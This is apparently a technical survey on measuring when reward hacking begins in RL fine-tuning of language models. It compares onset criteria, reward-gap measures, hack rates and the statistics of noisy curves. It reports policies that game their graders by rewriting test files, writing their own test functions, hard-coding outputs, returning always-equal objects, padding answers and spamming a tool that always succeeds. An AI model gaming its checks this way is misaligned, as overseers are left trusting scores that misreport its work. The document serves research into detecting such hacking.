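# Delayed onset of reward hacking: measuring how long proxy reward rises before true reward falls in RL fine-tuning

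## Proxy reward, true reward and how they come apart in training

In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, developers give an existing language model many prompts, score its answers, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is nearly always a stand-in for what the developers want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the familiar examples of user ratings as a stand-in for helpful conversation and passing unit tests as a stand-in for working code. Reward hacking occurs when training strengthens answers that score well but fail at the intended task. It often starts late, and a model may improve for hundreds of rounds of training before the quality of its answers begins to fall while the score keeps rising.

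### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Each round starts with a batch of prompts, and the policy samples several responses, or rollouts, for each one. A scoring procedure then gives each rollout a number, the proxy reward. An optimizer uses these scores to shift the model's weights slightly, making high-scoring rollouts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This update is one training step. Runs in this literature last from a couple of hundred steps to more than a thousand, and researchers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, along the way to test later.

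Most of the recent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group. The original version also divides this difference by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four rollouts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, so without the division the first two have an advantage of +0.5 and the last two have −0.5. The update makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. If one of the first two is a hack, meaning a rollout that scores high but fails the intended task, it has the same advantage as the one that completed the task.

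KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. To estimate it, one samples responses from the trained policy, takes for each the logarithm of the ratio between its probability now and its probability under the starting model, and averages. The result is zero if nothing has changed, and it is large if the policy now favors responses that the starting model would hardly ever have produced. Many recipes build a penalty from it, so that training maximizes

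average proxy reward − β × KL divergence,

where a larger β holds the policy closer to where it began. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give this as the standard objective for training on human preferences. KL divergence is also useful as a second clock beside the step count, since two runs at step 200 may have traveled very different distances.

### Three kinds of proxy

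True reward is performance on the intended task. For most tasks, researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate it with a gold evaluator, a better measure that is not used in training. The suitable gold evaluator depends on the proxy.

A learned reward model is a network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the network's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Once fitted to recorded choices, the network can score any response, but it also rewards whatever happened to accompany human approval in those choices, such as length or a confident tone. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter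 open model to write counseling replies, using a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. In a second experiment, on short stories, nearly every story at the end of training contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Their gold evaluator was an external benchmark for each task, while other researchers use a larger reward model.

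Developers can also have a second language model, the judge, score responses using a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. The judge marks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The judge can misapply the rubric, and the rubric can leave something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared candidate judges with a panel of three frontier models from different companies. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and common choice, wrongly credited about 10% of criteria on medical questions and 20% on science questions. They also sorted about 53,000 wrongly credited criteria from their training runs and found recognizable types of error. Judges passed responses that met only half of a two-part criterion, credited claims that the responses never stated, or accepted responses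 that matched only the general topic of a criterion.

A stronger judge or a panel can serve as the gold evaluator for errors of that sort. It helps less with a bad rubric if it grades by the same one, because a gold evaluator has to differ from the proxy where the proxy is wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even with a strong training judge, evaluators that graded by the rubric preferred the trained policy, while evaluators that graded without it preferred the original model.

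Automatic tests give a clear pass or fail, but they cover only some inputs, and a policy with access to the test files can change them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies the second weakness in a small environment where the policy must combine given numbers to reach a target. The policy receives one file for the solution and one for the test, and it can rewrite both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test returns True. The gold evaluator checks the expression against the original puzzle, which is exact and takes almost no compute. The hack rate is the share of rollouts that pass the test but fail the gold evaluator's check.

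Ordinary programming tasks offer no such exact check, so researchers use hidden tests instead. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in code, reports three cases in which a coding agent passed both the visible and hidden tests without a general solution, by exploiting a quirk in the distribution of the test cases. A hack rate based on hidden tests can therefore be too low.

### Two curves and two durations

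Proxy reward and estimated true reward can be plotted as two curves against training steps. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the rubric judge and no deliberately planted loophole. Every 20 steps, the training judge (proxy reward) and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (estimated true reward), graded the policy's answers to questions from a separate benchmark. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising and reached 72% by step 600. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more steeply, by 22 points from its peak.

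Yang and colleagues argue that the training judge being generous does not explain the divergence, because a fixed bias would shift a whole curve by a constant and could not make one curve fall while the other rises. This argument does not rule out that the stronger judge's own errors changed as the answers changed, so they also examined the late answers. They found them full of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure but contain little information.

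The counseling experiment shows the same pattern with a reward model as the proxy. On a benchmark scored from 1 to 6, the policy's score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37 after 200 steps, while the reward model's score kept rising. Baldo and colleagues had two other judge models grade the same conversations, and both sets of grades also peaked early and then declined.

The time to the turning point is the number of steps from the start of training until smoothed true reward peaks before a lasting fall. The divergence interval is the number of steps after that peak during which proxy reward still rises. In the medical run, the turning point came at about step 240, and the divergence interval had lasted about 360 steps when the comparison stopped at step 600. It may have continued beyond that. Both figures are approximate because measurements were 20 steps apart. Training was worth continuing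 only until the turning point. During the divergence interval, someone watching only proxy reward would have kept making the model worse while believing it was improving.

The onset of hacking depends on the criterion used to define it, and is not quite the same as either duration. Hacks can be fairly common before true reward starts to fall if genuine improvement still outweighs them.

In some runs, proxy and true reward do not diverge before training ends. Of the eight off-the-shelf models that Khalifa and colleagues trained on their puzzle, six never exploited the loophole and instead got better at arithmetic. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known bias in a judge, such as a bonus for self-praising responses, and used the judge's score without the bonus as the gold evaluator. Two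 of their eight settings showed no hacking. They suspect that the policy would have needed many more steps to find the bias. In general, a run that ends without divergence shows only that none occurred in the training time allowed.

At the other extreme, true reward may fall from the start. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied training against a checker that accepts some wrong answers. In their idealized model, correctness falls whenever the shift of accepted answers toward hacks lowers it more than the rise in acceptance raises it. This condition does not require an earlier period of improvement. Other things being equal, hacks also influence each update more when they make up a larger share of accepted answers, so a policy that starts with many hacks is at greater risk. When they trained an actual language model this way, the checker's reward rose while correctness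 fell.

### Why the delay matters

Developers often test a reward on a short pilot run before starting a long one, but a pilot can miss hacking that starts late. In the six planted-bias settings where hacking appeared, Wang and colleagues dated its onset to steps 68, 91, 116, 301, 460 and 478, using a criterion that combines the gap between the two scores with how often the shortcut appears in high-scoring responses. A 100-step pilot would have caught two of the six. All of these runs used one 4-billion-parameter model and biases that the researchers had planted, so these numbers will not carry over to other systems. They do show that onset can vary about sevenfold between settings, even with the same model and training method.

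Longer runs do not help reveal a fall in true reward if only proxy reward is tracked. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the medical policy of Mahmoud and colleagues did best on an outside health benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training judge's score did not show this decline. In all four of their main runs, it was highest at the last checkpoint or one evaluation earlier. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about runs on one or a few GPUs, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Cost is part of the reason people track proxy reward instead of true reward. Yang and colleagues paid at least 20 times as much per word for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as for GPT-4o-mini, so they could afford to use it for periodic checks but not for every rollout.

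Moya and colleagues prove that more thorough logging of the same signals would not solve the problem. Their proof compares two worlds with the same policy, prompts and checker. Every accepted answer is correct in the first world, but some are wrong in the second. The checker returns the same scores in both, so training produces the same updates and the same records, including the gradients. A monitor that uses only those records therefore cannot distinguish the two worlds. The proof assumes that the monitor has no other information about correctness. A gold evaluator has such information, as does a person who reads the rollouts and knows the subject.

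### When both scores fall

True reward can fall without reward hacking. RL training of language models is prone to instability, in which the policy degrades and both proxy and true reward fall.

Reward can fall during training for a purely numerical reason. Large training systems generate rollouts with one piece of software and compute updates with another, and small differences in arithmetic make the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same word. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics improved until step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on separate competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. In a comparable run without the mismatch, training reward kept rising to 0.753 and the competition score to 0.534. Both runs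 used the same reward function, so a flaw in it cannot explain the difference.

Tool use brings its own instabilities. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes abrupt reward collapse in models that learn to call tools over several turns. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) reports that going back to an earlier checkpoint often fails to prevent a collapse. The "hacking" in that title refers to spurious signals inside the training objective, not to fooling a grader.

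When reward rises but evaluation scores fall, Verma recommends checking the components of the reward and auditing the policy's behavior. When entropy (the variety of the policy's output) collapses, the first things to check are the entropy itself, the spread of the rewards and the length of the responses.

Reward hacking can cause mode collapse, in which a policy's varied behavior shrinks to a single pattern. In *Learning to Present* (2026), a model learned to make slide decks with a set of tools. One tool, for reviewing the deck, returned success on every call, and each success earned a bonus of 0.01. In a run without a KL penalty, the policy collapsed to calling only that tool.

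## What counts as the onset of reward hacking

Two research groups using different but valid criteria can date the start of hacking in the same training run more than 60 steps apart. One might choose the step when true reward begins to fall, and the other the step when hacks make up a quarter of all rollouts. To compare such criteria, let P(t) be the average proxy reward at training step t, T(t) the estimated average true reward, and H(t) the hack rate.

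### Whether a proxy can be hacked at all

The first formal definition of reward hacking has no time in it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

P(π) < P(π′) and T(π) > T(π′).

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. The owner values all three equally, but the robot earns a reward only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The two rewards rank these options in opposite orders, so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair. No such reversal would exist if the robot earned one reward for the attic and another for the bedroom.

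The definition covers every policy in a chosen set, even those training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set contains every policy that picks its actions with some randomness, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same score. Language models pick their words with some randomness, so nearly every imperfect proxy used to train one is probably hackable in this sense. But Skalse and colleagues note that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". For instance, most of the off-the-shelf models trained on the *Countdown-Code* puzzle never used its loophole.

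Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this definition too restrictive and define hacking relative to a base policy. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with true reward on the base policy's behavior. Hacking occurs when a policy trained on that proxy ends up with less true reward than the base policy had. The correlation requirement excludes rewards that never tracked the task, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. A policy with mediocre results isn't hacking unless it does worse than the base policy. In one of their experiments, a language model trained on a small reward model, with no penalty for moving away from the base policy, scored 9.2 on a larger reward model, compared with 16.4 for the base policy.

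If we apply this definition to each checkpoint in turn, the onset is the first step at which T(t) < T(0). The onset comes late in any run where true reward rises first, because true reward must lose all of its gains before it can fall below its starting value. The medical policy that had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450 would not yet count as hacking at that step.

### The peak of true reward

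The turning point, where smoothed T(t) peaks, comes much earlier in such runs. A turning point can also be defined without training steps. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does this for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The peak is the value of N, up to 8,192, that gives the highest gold reward.

This criterion does not use proxy reward. True reward also peaks in a run where both scores collapse for numerical reasons, so the peak alone cannot establish that hacking caused the fall. The peak can be identified only in hindsight.

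Some hacked runs have no clear peak in true reward. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy reward depended only on the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the response. Smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while true reward hovered around zero, but accuracy on a separate set of questions fell from 50% to 7%.

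The scoring of true reward hid most of that fall. Sahoo and Shenk gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On the separate questions, the original model was right about 50% of the time and wrong about 40%, for an average of +0.10. The trained model was right 7% of the time and wrong 4%, for an average of +0.03. It had mostly stopped giving answers, apparently because its responses had grown so long that they hit the length limit before the answer line. A gold evaluator that scored a blank as wrong would have shown a steep decline.

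### Opposite slopes

Comparing the directions of the two curves brings the proxy back in. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, states the condition from one step to the next:

P(t+1) > P(t) and T(t+1) < T(t).

This rules out a collapse of both scores. Wahi notes that it also excludes some hacking, since an exploit can be present from the start or can raise the proxy while quality stays the same. In one of Wahi's cases, which involved editing a prompt instead of training a model, the revised prompt adopted vocabulary that an AI judge favored. The judge's pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects, which was its actual job.

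Wang and colleagues, who planted biases in a judge, include such cases by defining hacking more loosely, as a rise in the part of the score that comes from the judge's bias while true reward falls or stays level. The legal run meets this looser definition but does not clearly meet the strict one. Neither definition covers hacks that spread while true reward is still rising, and in noisy data a single pair of steps can meet either one by chance.

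*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) uses the comparison of directions to classify each transition, meaning the change from one evaluated checkpoint to the next. A language-model judge's score stands in for true reward.

| Proxy reward | Judge's score | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Stable alignment |
| Rises | Falls | Reward hacking |
| Falls | Falls | Optimization collapse |
| Falls | Rises | Proxy under-alignment |
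| No change | No change | Conservative stagnation |
| Only one of the two changes | | Mixed or ambiguous |

Proxy under-alignment means the policy improved in a way the proxy penalizes. Abahana also uses a second judge to score the same responses and flags a transition as evaluator gaming when the two judges' scores move in opposite directions. This flag can apply to any class in which the first judge's score changes.

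Abahana labels a transition as mixed when the proxy rises but the judge's score stays level, so some cases that Wang and colleagues would count as hacking would not count for Abahana. The labels also depend on the tolerance, which is how large a change must be to count. When Abahana raised it from practically zero to 0.1, the number of hacking transitions between checkpoint averages fell from four to none. For individual prompts compared across the same checkpoints, the number fell only from 127 to 105. Getting an onset from these labels still requires a rule, such as taking the first hacking transition from which the judge's score does not recover.

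### The share of rollouts that are hacks

A hack-rate criterion ignores the averages and counts hacks. The onset is the first step at which the hack rate reaches a chosen level τ:

t(τ) = the first t with H(t) ≥ τ.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, set the threshold τ at 0.5 to mark when hacking becomes dominant. They call the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks t50. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, use a threshold of 25% and require hacking to reach it at two consecutive evaluations, so that one unusual batch doesn't count as onset.

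Some runs never reach the level, so Deng and colleagues record the last step of the training horizon as their onset. This keeps those runs in the data, but the recorded onset is only a lower bound.

Before anyone can compute a hack rate, someone has to decide which rollouts are hacks, and this takes cut-offs of its own. Beigi and colleagues trained models to write programs. The proxy reward was the share of tests that a program passed in an incomplete test suite, and the gold evaluator was the share it passed in the complete one. They sorted programs into four groups:

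- A hack scores at least 0.8 on the proxy and below 0.1 on the complete tests.
- A "narrow-honest" program scores at least 0.8 on the proxy and between 0.1 and 0.8 on the complete tests.
- A "robust-honest" program scores at least 0.8 on both.
- An ordinary failure scores below 0.8 on the proxy.

A program that satisfies the proxy therefore counts as a hack if it passes 9% of the complete tests, but not if it passes 11%. Raising the lower cut-off would move some narrow-honest programs into the hack group, so the onset would come earlier or stay the same.

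Deng and colleagues sort programs into hacks, correct solutions and everything else. In one of their two environments, the prompt states that a function called run_tests will check the program but doesn't show the function. The policy can write its own version, and a program that passes its own tests but fails the hidden ones counts as a hack. A correct solution must pass every hidden test and not be a hack.

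Their other environment shows the policy a few example tests, which it can pass by writing the expected outputs directly into its program. Many rollouts passed only the example tests because their programs were wrong, and far fewer had clearly hard-coded the outputs. Counting the wrong programs as hacks would make the initial hack rate much higher. Two studies that use the same τ can therefore measure different things if they define a hack differently.

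Hack rates also miss exploits that the labeling rules don't cover, and they don't measure whether the policy is getting better or worse overall.

### The gap between proxy and true reward

Another approach is to set a threshold for the gap, P(t) − T(t). It needs no labels for individual rollouts, but it does need both rewards to be on the same scale. A proxy that is too generous by a constant amount can show a large gap with nothing to exploit, as Wahi points out. Subtracting the starting gap removes the constant:

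[P(t) − T(t)] − [P(0) − T(0)].

This doesn't correct for a difference in units. Suppose the proxy is always twice the true reward. If true reward rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the proxy rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the gap doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 with no hacking.

Sahoo and Shenk correct for units with what they call the regret gap:

[P(t) − P(0)] − α × [T(t) − T(0)].

The factor α converts true reward into proxy units. It is estimated from the first tenth of training, on the assumption that the two rewards move together during that time. In the legal run, the regret gap ended at about 1.1, meaning the policy had gained about 1.1 units of proxy reward without a matching gain in true reward. But the proxy reward had no built-in connection to correctness, and the correlation between the two rewards stayed near zero, so there was little basis for estimating α. The method suits runs that begin with a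 clear period of improvement in true reward.

They also track the correlation itself over a moving window of recent rollouts. A value near 1 means the responses the proxy favors are also the better ones. A fall from a high value toward zero would be a usable sign of onset, but in the legal run the correlation was never high.

Even a well-calibrated gap between proxy and true reward can widen while the policy is improving. If true reward rises by 0.1 and the proxy by 0.3 on the same scale, the gap grows by 0.2, although there would be no reason to stop training yet.

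### A gap together with a visible shortcut

Wang and colleagues count an onset only when two signs appear together. In their planted-bias runs, a second judge awards a 0.5 bonus to some responses. The gap between the two scores therefore equals 0.5 times the share of responses that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.10 means that one response in five earns it. The two scores are in the same units because the researchers built one from the other.

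The other sign is the share of responses with a proxy reward of at least 0.99 that contain the shortcut. Fixed text-matching rules, rather than the judge, detect the shortcut. The onset is the first step at which both quantities, after light smoothing, reach their thresholds.

Requiring both a reward gap and a visible change in the text guards against false detections. In one run, the planted bias favored certain words, and some responses contained them before the shortcut had taken hold, so a word count alone could have dated the onset too early. A gap alone would show that more responses were receiving the bonus, but not that the text had visibly changed. To check whether the change was visible, five of the researchers rated 120 responses from around the onset without knowing which training step they came from. Pairs of raters gave the same rating 85% of the time on average.

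Wang and colleagues tried 12 pairs of thresholds on each run. For self-praise on medical questions, all 12 gave an onset between steps 460 and 466. For a bias toward a certain three-part format, the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443 because the model adopted the format gradually. The researchers use step 301 as the reference onset for this bias because more threshold pairs gave that step than any other, but a single number describes such a gradual change poorly.

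This criterion requires a clean score for comparison and a shortcut one already knows how to recognize. Controlled experiments have both, but an ordinary training run may have neither until someone finds the hack. The criterion does not require true reward to fall, so on that point it is looser than the same researchers' definition of hacking.

### One coding run with several onsets

The main run of Beigi and colleagues shows how far apart the criteria for onset can be. They trained a 14-billion-parameter open model on competitive programming problems, using an incomplete test suite with three known weaknesses. One of them let a program return an object that evaluates as equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected answer succeeds.

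The proxy pass rate rose to 0.86. The gold pass rate, measured on the complete tests, peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and ended at 0.12.

| Criterion | Training step |
|---|---|
| A hack has appeared | By 40 |
| True reward peaks | About 100 |
| Proxy rises while true reward falls | Soon after 100 |
| Hack rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations | About 164 |
| Hack rate of at least 50% (t50) | After 180 |

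The last row follows from the hack rate, which was about 40% at step 180 and later leveled off near 65%. A gap criterion could put the onset at almost any step in this range. The proxy pass rate never exceeded 0.86, so the gap was at most 0.37 at step 100. By the end it was about 0.74. A threshold of 0.5 would put the onset after the peak, while a threshold of 0.2 might put it before.

True reward fell for about 60 steps before hacks became common because narrow-honest programs, which pass the proxy but only part of the complete tests, spread first. Early in training, most programs that passed the proxy also passed the complete tests, but their share then shrank. If 30 out of every 100 rollouts go from passing all of the complete tests to passing half of them, the average score on those tests falls by 0.15, but the hack rate doesn't change because none of these programs scores below the 0.1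 cut-off. Outright hacks took over only in roughly the last 60 steps of the run.

Whether hacking began near step 100 or near step 164 depends on how one interprets these intermediate programs. They are labeled "honest" based only on their test scores. Such a program could be a real attempt at the task with a bug, or the result of training that had begun to favor whatever the incomplete tests let through. Beigi and colleagues lean toward the second interpretation when they describe narrow-honest programs as "proxy-conditioned behavior". On that interpretation, training on the proxy was already moving the policy away from the task at step 100, and the 25% criterion detected only the more blatant stage.

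The threshold level also affects whether a run counts as having an onset. A 7-billion-parameter model trained in the same way finished with a hack rate of 48%. It very likely had an onset under the 25% criterion, but it had none under t50 unless its hack rate reached 50% earlier in training. A study that used only t50 would probably record no onset for this run, although nearly half of the model's final programs were hacks.

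### Choosing a criterion

The peak of true reward is the right criterion for choosing which checkpoint to keep, because true reward is what the developer wants to maximize. A policy with a few hacks may still be the best one available. The directions of the proxy and true reward curves then help explain the fall in true reward by distinguishing hacking from a collapse that needs a different fix. To judge whether training was worth doing at all, the developer should compare the trained policy with the base policy.

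Hack rates are better for comparing how quickly an exploit spreads under different training settings, as long as the level and the labeling rules stay the same. The joint criterion works well as ground truth for testing automatic detectors, which is how Wang and colleagues use it. Without a planted shortcut, the gap relative to its starting value can show that the proxy needs checking, but it should not be reported as an onset without the two curves it is computed from.

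Some hacks are serious even when they are rare, such as a policy disabling the tests that check its work. For these hacks, the first confirmed case matters more than any average. In the coding run, the first confirmed case came at least 60 steps before true reward peaked, while both curves still looked healthy.

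## Locating the onset in noisy training curves

Even with a chosen criterion, the onset is hard to date because training curves are noisy and people read them differently. Verma trained a search agent on a weighted sum of a correctness score and several behavior scores, and writes that its reward and accuracy "came apart at step 1302 and never rejoined". But a table in the same chapter shows that accuracy on held-out questions had already fallen from about 26.8% at step 500 to about 19.9% at step 1000. The training score had reached about 0.50 by then, and Verma labels the step-1000 row as hacking. At step 1302, the training score itself collapsed as responses grew too long and were cut off. Verma doubled the length limit, but the score collapsed again at step 1416, so Verma blames the structure of the reward rather than the length.

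True reward had therefore been falling for at least 300 steps before the step given in the text. The book's introduction gives another account, in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, although Verma describes step 500 as real success. Without an accuracy figure between steps 500 and 1000, nobody can place the turning point more precisely than before step 1000.

People tend to date the onset by the most striking feature of a plot, which usually comes well after the onset itself. A language-model agent made the same mistake in an early trial by Wang and colleagues, who had planted known biases in a judge and had the agent search the logs of one run for the onset. The agent compared mainly the first and last checkpoints and answered step 631, the last one, while their reference onset was step 116.

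### A fixed procedure

Wang and colleagues wanted dates that anyone could reproduce, so they wrote down a calculation and applied it to every hacked run in their test environment, CHERRL. It looks for the two signs described in the previous section, a reward gap and a visible shortcut:

1. At each training step, average the difference between the proxy reward and the clean score over all rollouts.
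2. Among rollouts with a proxy reward of at least 0.99, compute the percentage that contain the shortcut. If fewer than 20 rollouts score that high, leave the step blank.
3. Smooth both series with a five-step centered average, which replaces each value with the mean of the values from two steps before to two steps after. Skip the blanks.
4. Pair each of three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with each of four shortcut thresholds (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). For each of the 12 pairs, find the first step at which both smoothed series have reached their thresholds.
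5. Take the step that occurs most often among the 12 as the onset, choosing the earlier one in a tie. Report the earliest and latest of the 12 as an interval.

The minimum of 20 rollouts excludes the most extreme values but leaves some noise. A share of 20% measured on 20 independent responses has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and averaging five such steps reduces it to about 4 points.

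The gap is much less noisy because Wang and colleagues compute it as a difference in which the same clean score appears in both terms and cancels out. When two of them graded responses by hand, the clean judge's scores differed from theirs by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the cancellation, an error that large would make a threshold of 0.10 unreliable. The errors don't cancel in the true reward curve, so any drift in them would move its peak.

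The top-scoring group overstates how common the shortcut is. A response that earns the 0.5 bonus for the planted bias needs a clean score of only 0.49 to enter the group, while any other response needs 0.99. Suppose that 10% of responses use the shortcut and earn the bonus, that half of these have a clean score of at least 0.49, and that a tenth of the remaining responses reach 0.99. The top group then contains 5% of the batch with the shortcut and 9% without it. Its shortcut share is therefore 36%, which passes the strictest threshold even though only 10% of all responses use the shortcut. The gap at that point is just 0.05, so the onset should not be marked until the gap has grown.

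This affects the choice of the most frequent step. If the gap is always the later sign to arrive, each of the three gap thresholds produces its own step four times. When the three steps differ, they tie, and the rule picks the earliest. The same happens if the shortcut share is always later. The reference onset is then the step under the most lenient threshold rather than a typical one. In five of the six hacked runs, the reference onset is the first step of the interval.

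### What the intervals cover

| Task and planted bias | Onset | Interval | Width in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 4 |
| Medical questions, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 6 |
| Medical questions, friendly tone | 68 | 68–79 | 11 |
| Instruction following, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 14 |
| Instruction following, certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 46 |
| Instruction following, three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 142 |

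A narrow interval means that the curves crossed the whole range of thresholds within a few steps, so the exact threshold hardly matters. A wide interval can mean that the shortcut spread gradually, as the three-part format did, or that some responses already contained it before the policy began to exploit it, as in the 46-step case.

These ranges show how the onset step depends on the thresholds. They are not confidence intervals, and they leave out sampling error, the choice of smoothing window and differences between repeated runs. A different criterion can easily give an onset step outside them. Wang and colleagues also tracked the shortcut share alone in the format run, using another kind of smoothing, and it reached 20% at step 171, 130 steps before the reference onset.

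The choice between those two criteria can change the conclusion of an experiment. Wang and colleagues repeated the format run with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. From the smallest bonus to the largest, the reference onset moved from step 316 to step 262, but the step at which the shortcut share reached 20% moved only from 171 to 169. This may be partly because the gap is measured in units of reward. If the thresholds stayed the same, a gap of 0.10 requires a third of responses to earn the bonus when it is worth 0.3, but only a tenth when it is worth 1.0. A larger bonus would then make the onset earlier even if the policy behaved identically.

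The blinded audit by five of the researchers supports the claim that raters can agree on how prominent the shortcut is in a response, which is narrower than the claim that the onset dates are correct. They drew 120 responses from four of the six runs, taking ten from before, ten from around and ten from after the onset in each. Each rater marked the shortcut as absent, weak or dominant. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.897. All five raters gave the same rating to 85 responses, and in 34 of the other 35 the ratings differed by only one level.

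So people who know what to look for can agree on whether a response shows the shortcut. But the raters didn't estimate the onset, and ten responses per period are too few to place it at a particular step. All five raters also co-wrote the study and had trained on shared examples, so outsiders might agree less. The audit left out the two runs with the earliest onsets.

### Smoothing and lag

A centered average suits a study of finished runs, but it can't run live without a delay, because a five-step average at step 100 needs the data from steps 101 and 102. It also spreads a sudden change over earlier and later steps. If the hack rate jumps from 0 to 1 at step 100, the five-step average is already 0.2 at step 98, so a threshold of 0.2 places the onset two steps too early.

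Someone watching a run as it happens has to use a trailing average, which covers only the current step and earlier ones. A trailing average of w values describes the middle of its window, so on a steadily rising curve it lags by

(w − 1)/2 values.

A simple trailing average of five values lags a steady rise by two values, which is two training steps if measurements are one step apart and 40 if they are 20 steps apart. An exponential average, which gives each value a fixed fraction d of the weight of the next newer one, lags by d/(1 − d) values. Wang and colleagues used d = 0.9 when they tracked the shortcut share in the format run, so their smoothed curve would lag a steady rise by about nine steps.

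Averaging over a window of w independent measurements divides the standard error by √w, so halving the noise requires a window four times as long, which roughly quadruples the lag.

A reward curve may also lag behind the change it is meant to show. Verma puts this lag at roughly 50 to 100 steps in the book's own runs, and suggests measuring it by shifting the training-reward curve along the held-out accuracy curve until the two correlate best. This works while the curves have the same shape, but once hacking makes them diverge, the shift with the highest correlation no longer measures a delay.

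### Sampling error and false crossings

A hack rate is an estimate from a limited number of rollouts. If the true rate is p and the n rollouts are independent, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 0.25 and 256 rollouts, this comes to

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 256) ≈ 0.027.

The error is larger in practice because the rollouts aren't independent. In the default setup of Deng and colleagues, who defined t50, each step's 256 rollouts are 16 answers to each of 16 programming problems. If one problem is easy to hack, most of its 16 answers may be hacks, and they add much less information than answers to 16 different problems would.

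Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models. It is the factor by which clustering increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1).

B is the number of rollouts per prompt, and ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. The simple formula holds when ρ is 0, but when ρ is 1, each prompt counts as a single observation, however many rollouts it has. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the clustered standard error as a sliding scale between these extremes.

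The correlation ρ between rollouts from the same prompt can be large. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied when language models mention people by name, measured 0.258 among answers to the same prompt. The value for hacking will differ, but if it were the same, 16 rollouts per prompt would give a design effect of 4.87 and raise the standard error from 0.027 to about 0.06. The 256 rollouts would then carry about as much information as 53 independent ones. Sampling more prompts with fewer rollouts each would help more than adding rollouts to the same prompts.

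Noise of this size makes the first crossing of a threshold come too early. If a policy has a constant hack rate of 0.20 and the onset threshold is 0.25, the measured rate reaches the threshold by chance in about 3% of steps, even with 256 independent rollouts per step. Over 50 steps, the probability of at least one false crossing is nearly 80%.

In the imagined run, requiring two consecutive evaluations at the threshold, as Beigi and colleagues do, would cut the probability of a false onset within 50 steps from nearly 80% to about 4%. But if the rollouts are clustered as above, the threshold is less than one standard error away. A single false crossing then has a probability of about 18% per step, and requiring two in a row still gives a false onset within those 50 steps about three times in four. The number of consecutive evaluations needed therefore depends on the true standard error.

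Requiring persistence across two evaluations also delays detection, because a monitor can't raise an alarm until the second. In a finished run, one can still record the first as the onset. Reports should state which evaluation they use, because the two onsets differ by one evaluation interval.

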